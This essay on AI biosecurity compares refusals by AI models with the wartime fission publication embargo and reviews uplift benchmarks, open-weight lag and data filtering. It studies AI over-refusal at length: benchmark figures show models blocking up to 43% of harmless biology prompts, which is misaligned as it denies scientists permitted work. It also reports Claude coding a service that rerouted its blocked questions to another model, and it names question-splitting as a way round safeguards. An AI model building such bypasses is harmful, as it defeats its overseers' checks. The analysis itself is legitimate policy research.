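Tests on newer models have produced mixed results. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked models for complete laboratory plans of a kind that molecular biologists make routinely. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks that asked for a full procedure. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge. Their failed plans looked complete and confident, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistake.

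*ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. After people showed the model the error messages from its first drafts, the robot completed all three experiments successfully. A robot doesn't need muscle memory, so using one avoids part of the barrier that novices face. But a novice would need access to a robot, and three successes at one standard procedure provide little evidence about harder work.

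Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against reading too much into such results. A model's ability to find errors that researchers planted in a published procedure is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed. Low scores can also mislead, because a plan that fails a benchmark may still be useful to a person who can correct it.

An increase in laboratory success also need not produce an equal increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's outcome, and on average they expected far more participants to succeed than actually did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasters had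 just been too optimistic about novices, but it makes sense that the two numbers differ, because causing an outbreak takes more than laboratory skill.

### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its April 2026 safety report, defines the lower one, CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that nobody has developed before.

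The two thresholds roughly correspond to different parts of the formula. Many people have a science degree, so a model that crosses CB-1 could increase the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Far fewer people could attempt a novel weapon, but vaccines and treatments might not work against it, which would raise the harm per success.

In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold, and called the remaining catastrophic risk very low but not negligible. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" (*Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its report). It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the 5.1 models, again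 with some uncertainty (*System Card*, 2026).

Anthropic also reworded the higher threshold during the year, which had previously described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. A company that sets its own threshold, tests its own model and then rewrites the threshold should expect some suspicion, even if each step was reasonable.

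In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic took these as evidence that states of concern have serious dual-use research programmes whose staff routinely get around Anthropic's access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. This suggests that at least some of the people a restriction has to stop are trained scientists, whom the trial with novices did not study.

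### What sceptics and their critics make of this

Sceptics can point out that in the large laboratory trial, people with unrestricted models completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. They can add that the trial gave everyone a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. The newer models still produce plans with mistakes that only an expert would notice, so novices cannot safely rely on them, and the experts who can correct the mistakes need the models less. Sceptics can also argue that a free model may be nearly as good as the one that refuses.

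Some advocates of precaution reply that novices are the wrong group to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. An expert in one field may be able to spot a bad plan in a neighbouring field but not write a good one, and a model could save that person months. The *CB Threat Models* notes report that Mythos Preview saved even experts substantial time. The sceptics' argument works for complete beginners and top specialists, but many people fall between those groups.

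Warren's argument about the "disparity of risk" also supports precaution. A court can correct a mistaken order against a magazine, and a company can restore an answer it wrongly blocked, but nobody can undo a nuclear war or a pandemic. This concern is more pressing because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

But Warren's argument needs a limit, since almost any science could contribute to a catastrophe somehow. The formula provides one, because a refusal averts no harm, however large the harm per success, if the person can get equally good help elsewhere and isn't discouraged from trying. Blocking textbook facts therefore achieves very little. The case for blocking is much stronger when someone wants a model to assemble a dangerous procedure from scattered sources or work out why the procedure keeps failing. Few people may be able to do that themselves, and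 for the worst pathogens even a small difference in the chance of success could matter a great deal.

Nobody has run a laboratory trial like Hong's to measure how small the difference is for the models of late 2026. A useful trial would include people with some scientific training as well as beginners, and would let the comparison group use the best free models, since many people would turn to those after a refusal.

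## Can limits on information be enforced?

If people can turn to a free model when another refuses them, a limit on information works only if nearly everyone who has the information takes part. Physicists faced this problem when they tried to keep nuclear fission research out of journals. Their 1939 attempt failed within weeks, but many of the same people succeeded in 1940. Comparing the two attempts helps show what makes such a limit work.

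### How the 1939 pact failed

In fission, a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei, and this chain reaction could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933, was in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

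Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a possibility he considered remote, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

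The Columbia physicists had just made the same discovery. As they were finishing their papers, German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi went along with colleagues who wanted to hold the papers back. When he heard about the French article, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depended on that number.

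Szilard's friends quickly gathered support. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a laboratory in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr agreed to help, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The group also recruited John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers. On 31 March they cabled Paris to propose that authors keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them.

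Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed for its research. A news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had made his group's discovery in February, so the discovery seemed to be public already.

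In April, Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about it, and a British physicist warned his government. Both governments then started official research programmes.

### The embargo of 1940

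After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. The American government would not impose censorship, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

By then Szilard was persuading people one at a time. He had withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and their result showed that carbon would do. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for fission,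 later named plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* published an article from Berkeley that described the first step towards plutonium. Its two authors had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and their protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already organising a system to stop such papers.

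According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the American bomb project, editors who doubted whether they should print a paper sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it among the six members of his subcommittee and then told the editors what to do. The system was voluntary. Breit also told editors that he expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This addressed one of the objections to the 1939 pact, that scientists who kept quiet would lose the credit. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) recounts that in 1946 three physicists were discussing by letter whether it was time to print the withheld papers.

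Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication". The war made this easier, because military work soon occupied so many physicists that hardly any papers reached the committee.

The silence about carbon may have mattered most. German scientists concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. No one can know whether the Germans would have trusted it or built a reactor in time, but it would have given them a reason to check their own result.

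### A gap in the journals

The embargo itself was not secret. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, also noticed the lack of publications while trying to keep up with his field. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

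The letter may not have made much difference. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, pointed out that Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union relied heavily on spies for those details.

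AI companies give similar clues more openly. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it described what the model could do, partly to explain the decision. Rival developers then knew that such abilities were achievable. Peierls wrote that Soviet scientists had the same advantage after 1945, because they knew that a bomb would work.

### What made silence possible

The embargo met four conditions that AI developers meet only in part.

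| Condition | Fission research in 1940 | AI answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few people have the information | A small number of laboratories | Few developers can build the strongest models, but anyone can download slightly weaker ones |
| They agree that it is dangerous | Mostly, as France was falling | Partly |
| It gets out through few channels | A few journals, above all the *Physical Review* | One channel if the company runs the model, and very many once people can download it |
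| No rival publishes first | Britain, France and Germany had already gone quiet | Rivals release similar models within months |

The 1939 pact met the condition about channels but not the ones about agreement and rivals. The cryptographers' voluntary review was helped by the field's small size, but the most important methods were already public when it began.

For AI, the number of users matters less than the number of developers whose models could give a dangerous answer. Those developers agree about some dangers. Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, says it does not want its releases to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports that China proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware. But developers who agree that hacking tools are dangerous can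 still disagree about how much a model should refuse.

AI companies' clearest advantage over journals is their control of the channel. Breit saw only the papers that editors sent him and could not hear what physicists said at conferences. A company can check every exchange on its own servers, though determined people can sometimes get around the safeguards on any model.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, neither the company nor a government can withdraw the model from use. A US government order was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but if their weights had been published, no order could have removed the copies from computers around the world.

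Some control may remain possible because the largest open models are too big for most people to run at home. Moonshot's largest open models have nearly three trillion parameters, so many users reach them through companies that rent out computing power. Those companies could screen requests much as Anthropic does. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. But many companies in many countries host models, so a user who dislikes one company's filter can try another.

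Competition also puts AI developers in Joliot's position, because a developer that holds back may lose customers or investors to one that doesn't, and it can't be sure that others will keep their word. Szilard saw a similar problem in 1940 and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications, but no such fund exists for AI companies.

### The same question to different models

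The earlier question about patient samples came from a small comparison in September 2026. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who work with microbial genomes, wanted to know how a soap-like plant compound helps laboratories break open the human cells in a patient's sample to make the microbes easier to find. *Asking open models about molecular biology* describes how they gave the same research task to two Claude models and four open-weight models.

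Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the other models, including its predecessor Opus 5, answered in 3 to 27 minutes. Quick, an expert on the subject, wrote the question and graded the answers. He gave Opus 5 75% and the open models between 60% and 85%, and rated the factual accuracy of every answer as high.

The two highest scores came from open models on their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 ran on "high". On "high", Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 and the others scored lower. Maximum effort raised DeepSeek's score from 60% to 85%, a larger difference than between any two models on the same setting. The ranking therefore means little, but all four open models gave a useful answer.

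Switching models was also cheap. DeepSeek's better answer cost five cents, and the whole comparison cost $4.59 through a service that passes questions to models hosted elsewhere, so the researchers did not have to download anything.

The prompt was harmless, and Constantinides and Quick acknowledge that it is a "single example". It shows that a user can get an answer despite a refusal, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that open models give equally good help with dangerous work.

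British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 more dangerous tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack other systems, according to their evaluation, published by NIST, the US standards agency. But K3 was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In this test, K3's lack of ability limited it more than its safeguards did.

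### Taking the knowledge out before release

A developer that can't control a model after releasing it can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, and people who have the weights can often recover it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the training text works better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power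 used for training.

The researchers then asked the models biology questions that experts had chosen as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. One was about the mutations seen when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the kind of detail the NSABB wanted to keep out of journals in 2011. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they beat chance but still did worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

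The researchers also tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the models further on threat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of this training on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred rounds. Filtering also remained effective after further training on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model for its own use.

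O'Brien and colleagues are rather cautious about whether this is enough. Someone able to run a hundred rounds of training can probably run many thousands. They expect the greater obstacle to be finding good text to train on. The set of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it was designed to be fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take money and expertise, and an attacker with that much expertise may not need the model.

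The filtered models could still use a paper's abstract when the researchers supplied it. This gap matters less when a paper is easy to find and understand. It could be useful for models that a company runs itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let only trusted users connect a filtered model to a library of dual-use research.

The study's models were also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and its tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan an experiment. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains, a possibility the study could not test.

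### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. It removed hacking-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model later learned by trial and error, but kept general programming material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models had to find and exploit real software flaws.

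| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over the older model.

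The removal achieved what Moonshot wanted. K3.1 Pro was slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's model, and would have been better without the removal. On this test, the release therefore added little to what people could already download, although it was a large advance over K3, which had come out only a few months earlier.

The effect was much weaker than in the biology study, probably because hacking relies more on general skill. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, such as a particular mutation. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, and filtering out everything useful for that would leave a model unable to write code.

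Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing the models' hacking skills also weakens that help.

### Is an imperfect limit useless?

After Joliot's reply, the head of the Columbia group decided that any attempt at secrecy was hopeless. Now that open models exist, people say much the same about refusals by AI models. They argue that if some other source will answer, a refusal hurts honest users without stopping the people it is meant to stop.

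The events of 1940 are good evidence against the general form of this argument. Physicists had already published the number of neutrons per fission, and the *Physical Review* had printed the first step towards plutonium. The embargo still kept back the carbon measurement and Turner's prediction, which were both probably more useful to a bomb programme than anything already published. A limit can therefore fail on some facts and still protect others. Weart similarly concludes that restraint which comes late may be "far better than never".

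The comparison with scientific publishing is weaker for open models, because a leaked paper reveals one result, while a released model can answer questions on every subject it has learned. If an open model were as good as a closed one, almost all of the closed model's refusals would become pointless at once. So the value of refusing depends largely on how far open models are behind closed ones.

Making information harder to get has some value even when another source exists. Some people who think about doing harm are impatient or badly informed, and a refusal may stop them. But five cents and a few minutes are not much of an obstacle, and a refused user may switch to a model on a private computer, where no company can notice a pattern and close the account. For questions that are only slightly risky, a company might learn more by answering and keeping records.

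### How long the delay lasts

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of about 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions were private. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can train their models to do well on public questions.

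These figures describe general ability, and the gap may differ for a particular danger. Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at attacking networks, but the security company Irregular wrote in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that open models were advancing quickly along the path closed ones had taken. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored above zero on one of Irregular's hacking tests.

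Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 people a year try to cause some harm, and that a closed model would raise their chance of success from 1% to 3%. If an equally helpful open model arrives after four months, 20 people will have tried by then, and refusing to help them prevents 20 × (3% − 1%) = 0.4 successes. If the open model takes eight months to arrive, refusing prevents 0.8. Once the open model is available, further refusals prevent almost nothing.

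Even these figures are too high if people can simply wait. A delay permanently prevents harm only if the attacker gives up, someone catches him, or defenders use the time to protect themselves.

Limits on information can sometimes be enforced in computer security. Four months is long enough to fix a particular flaw, though not the whole backlog that Mythos Preview created. Users also have to receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. An attacker who does this doesn't need the strongest closed model, so withholding that model gives no protection in the days between a fix becoming public and users receiving it.

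A four-month delay is too short to develop a new vaccine and give it to most of a population, but it might be long enough for DNA manufacturers to update the software that screens their orders. Filtering the training text could lengthen the delay, because an open model that matches a closed one in general ability might still know much less about viruses. A longer delay depends on other developers filtering too, and on filtering working in much larger models than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained.

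A company's reason for refusing a particular question will therefore probably weaken within months, unless open developers withhold the same knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against relying on what others will publish applies less here, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If several open models answer a question well, as they did with the one about patient samples, a company that keeps refusing it mostly sends its customers elsewhere. But new models bring new abilities, which open models again take time to match.

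## Who should decide, and what does refusing too much cost?

While a company's model is more capable than the free ones, somebody has to decide which questions it should refuse, and revise the decision as the free models catch up. Usually the company does this itself. Governments and scientific boards made similar decisions about research for decades, and the people affected kept making the same complaints.

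### What a fair review needs

The secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device gave no reason and no end date. The president could have taken unlimited time to decide on Daniel Bernstein's licence application, and Bernstein could not have challenged the final decision in court. NIH had paid for the bird flu experiments, yet it also managed the board that reviewed the papers. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies covered far more than the dangerous ones.

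In a fair review, the reviewers would know the subject, give their reasons, keep to a deadline and cover a narrow range of material. They would have no stake in the outcome, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to someone else. The cryptographers' 1981 scheme had several of these features, including an appeal committee, but its reviewer, the NSA, had an obvious stake in the outcome.

Reviewers without such constraints will probably restrict too much, even if they mean well. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) explain why in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*. Hardly anyone thanks a regulator for allowing a study that leads to a vaccine ten years later, but everyone blames the regulator if a terrorist uses the study. Researchers who can't predict what a regulator will object to may also drop harmless projects.

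Evans and colleagues don't want to leave the decision to scientists either, because scientists often lack the classified information needed to judge a risk, and their careers depend on publishing. Journals have their own interests too. After the NSABB approved the paper on the 1918 flu virus, the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

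One proposal is to borrow safeguards from free speech law, such as the separation of powers. Courts can strike down a law partly because judges don't face the same electoral pressure as the politicians who passed it, and a research regulator could have similar independence. The NSABB lacked that independence. In 2014 NIH dismissed its remaining original members, just as concern about gain-of-function research was growing.

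Another is strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, that it is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would work. Evans and colleagues would apply a similar test to suppressing research results and a less demanding one to milder measures.

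They also describe a restriction with a clear end. In 2014 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, with no known antitoxin. They withheld its genetic sequence until an antitoxin was found, and published the sequence in June 2015 after finding that an existing antitoxin worked.

### What AI companies offer

| Feature | What AI companies do |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Publish general rules, but rarely explain a particular refusal |
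| Deadlines | Refuse at once, usually with no date for reconsidering the rule |
| Expert reviewers | Ask experts to help write the rules, then let software apply them |
| Appeal | Mostly hear complaints themselves |
| Narrow scope | Differ a great deal |
| Independence | Write the rules, apply them and sell the product |

AI companies' strongest qualification for deciding is their access to expertise. Anthropic consulted specialists inside and outside the company when it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in August 2026, but no specialist reads an ordinary request before the classifier blocks it.

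Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, and appeals are harder to provide at that scale. Some decisions allow no appeal. Anthropic runs a biosecurity check on each application to its free-credit programme for scientists, and the programme's rules make Anthropic's decisions "final and binding". Losing free credits is a small matter, but refusing appeals would be much harder to defend if researchers lost access to a model they depend on.

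The lack of deadlines has affected biologists most. Fable 5 came out in June with almost all biology blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that researchers in biology and chemistry would stay limited to its weaker Opus models "for now", although the first participants had joined a programme giving access to the stronger ones. In September, Anthropic still expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". A secrecy order without an end date is much worse than a wait for a better model, but researchers cannot plan around either.

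### Two scores for each model

Outsiders can measure how narrow a company's restrictions are by asking its model a set of dangerous and harmless questions. The biosecurity group SecureBio has built a benchmark for this. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into three tiers. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus.

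| Tier | Prompts | Example of a subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading the screening of DNA orders | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and safe questions about risky topics | Everyone |

The refuse score is the percentage of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that a model declines. The permit score is the percentage of the 144 prompts in the last tier that it answers. Both scores assume that the user is an unverified member of the public. If a model with a perfect refuse score treats every user this way, it also refuses verified researchers, who SecureBio thinks should be able to ask more than a third of those 398 prompts.

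In July 2026, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reported results for 52 models. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the risky prompts, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Every open-weight model refused less than half. The models differed much less on harmless prompts. All of them answered at least 75%, and many answered every one. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were usually about dangerous subjects, so these models seemed to misjudge which questions on those subjects were dangerous rather than refuse biology in general.

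By October one model was far below that range. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts (about 54) on 29 October and 56.7% (about 82) a week later, while its refuse score stayed near 99%.

| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
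| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | About 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | About 97–99% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |

The scores for Beam come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which ranked it second of 13 models at refusing risky prompts. The other 12 models answered between 97.7% and 100% of the harmless prompts.

SecureBio traced the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks outside the models, which suggests that the companies adjusted their filters. Earlier in the year, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the risky prompts to refusing 74%, without answering fewer harmless ones. At least from a low starting point, a company can refuse many more dangerous questions without refusing more legitimate ones.

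Such changes may also soon make a score in a launch document outdated. A scientist who builds a project around a model can find a month later that it refuses questions it used to answer.

Opus 5.5's filter would probably fail strict scrutiny on these numbers. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but a filter that blocks 43% of the questions everyone should be able to ask isn't narrowly tailored to it. American courts don't apply this test to a private company's choices, but they might if the government ordered the company to use the filter.

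### When a model does the whole task

Biologists also use AI agents for complete research tasks, such as analysing a set of results. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared how often agents refused routine tasks with how often they refused tasks containing a hidden hazard. Marshall and colleagues report that the test used 61 routine tasks from the scientific literature and 46 hazardous ones.

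Agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks. When LatchBio asked the agents directly to do the work, they refused legitimate research more often than the disguised threats. One likely reason is that honest researchers name the pathogen and the purpose, while people hiding a hazard leave out the words that trigger a filter.

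A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is good at recognising danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 141 prompts in groups of three. The prompts in each group described the same kind of task and differed only in how risky the biology was. A model that refused all three would have a high refusal rate without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

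Refusals can also make it harder to find out what a model can do. The biology leaderboard *UBio ARCK* left out the Claude models because they refused so many of its tasks, which means scientists can't use it to compare Claude with other models.

### Forty-three thousand refusals

Suppose people ask a model 100,000 borderline biology questions, of which 20 are malicious. These two numbers are invented. If the model refuses at the same rates as Opus 5.5 did in November, it refuses about 99% of the malicious questions (19.8 on average) and 43.3% of the legitimate ones (about 43,300). Only about one refusal in 2,200 stops a malicious user.

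At the October rate, the model would have refused about 62,700 legitimate questions. Because of the November change, it answered about 19,400 of them, with almost no loss of protection.

A model that behaved like Grok 4.7 in November, refusing 80% of the malicious questions and about 2% of the rest, would refuse 16 malicious questions and about 2,000 legitimate ones. The stricter model would refuse roughly four more malicious questions and about 41,000 more legitimate ones, or nearly 11,000 extra legitimate questions for each extra malicious one.

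That could still be worthwhile. If each refusal delays an honest user by ten minutes, 11,000 refusals take up about one person's working year. If a malicious answer had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that killed ten million people, stopping it would save ten lives on average. But a refusal saves almost nobody if the malicious user can get the same help from a free model, and it may do far more harm than a ten-minute delay if it ends a drug project.

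### Why real users are different

The 43% figure is far too high as an estimate for biology questions in general, because the experts who wrote the harmless prompts deliberately put many of them close to the boundary, where filters make most of their mistakes. Ordinary users mostly ask about homework, symptoms or test results. The figure may be closer to the true rate for a virologist's questions.

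The 99% may also be too high. The benchmark's risky questions are fairly direct, and SecureBio has not yet added tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) or prompts in languages other than English. A determined attacker can split a dangerous question into several that look harmless, or reword it and try again.

The benchmark also relies on one group of experts' judgement about what is dangerous. Another group might move some prompts to a different tier, which would change a model's scores even if its behaviour stayed the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a refusal rate does not measure what users lose when a model refuses. Some refused users get what they need from a weaker model a moment later, while others give up.

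### Working scientists on the banned list

Companies can look at real users but often can't tell what they intend. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a search through 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. The search found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some had notable dual-use potential.

The report's five detailed biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

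The request had come through an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Its developers knew their customers disliked refusals, so they sent blocked questions to another company's model. Claude wrote much of the later code for this rerouting, which the developers presented to it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

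The filters let other work through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filters allowed this because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. Another researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and software for improving them. The goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas could also help someone design a paralysing poison.

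Anthropic banned the account in the venom case for evading its regional limits, and gave the same reason for banning accounts in another case, on toxins. This rule is clearer to enforce than one based on intent, because location is much easier to establish. But it means a ban isn't evidence that the researcher was building a weapon. The headline of McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, could easily suggest otherwise.

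Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, countries and details of their work, partly because identifying them could expose them to harm. This was considerate, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the company interpreted the cases correctly. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when intent is so unclear, and that it should offer its strongest biology abilities only to trusted users.

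### Proving who you are

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) sets out how trusted access might work. It begins with a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. An attacker can invent a reason for asking, so the model needs information that is harder to fake than a stated reason.

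Under his proposal, a company and outside experts would sort sensitive topics into categories and decide what proof users need to unlock each category. An identity check costing under $2 per user might be enough for moderately risky topics, while the riskiest might require an official biosafety certificate. If a model's answer fell into a category the user had not unlocked, the system would normally refuse and explain which proof was missing. If the classification was uncertain, the system could answer and keep a more detailed record.

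If a company already refuses a question for everyone, letting users prove who they are can only help honest users, who can still accept the refusal instead. Safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. Wybitul admits that the case is weaker for questions that models now answer freely, because honest users would have to prove who they are to get the same answers. He estimates that even a crude system that required proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries would come disproportionately from people who study disease.

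The trusted access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic already work somewhat like arrangements that give approved researchers the sensitive data behind a paper. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, and the company developed its access arrangements for Mythos 5.1's biology abilities with the US government. Unlike a dataset, however, a model can keep producing new material after the company has approved the user.

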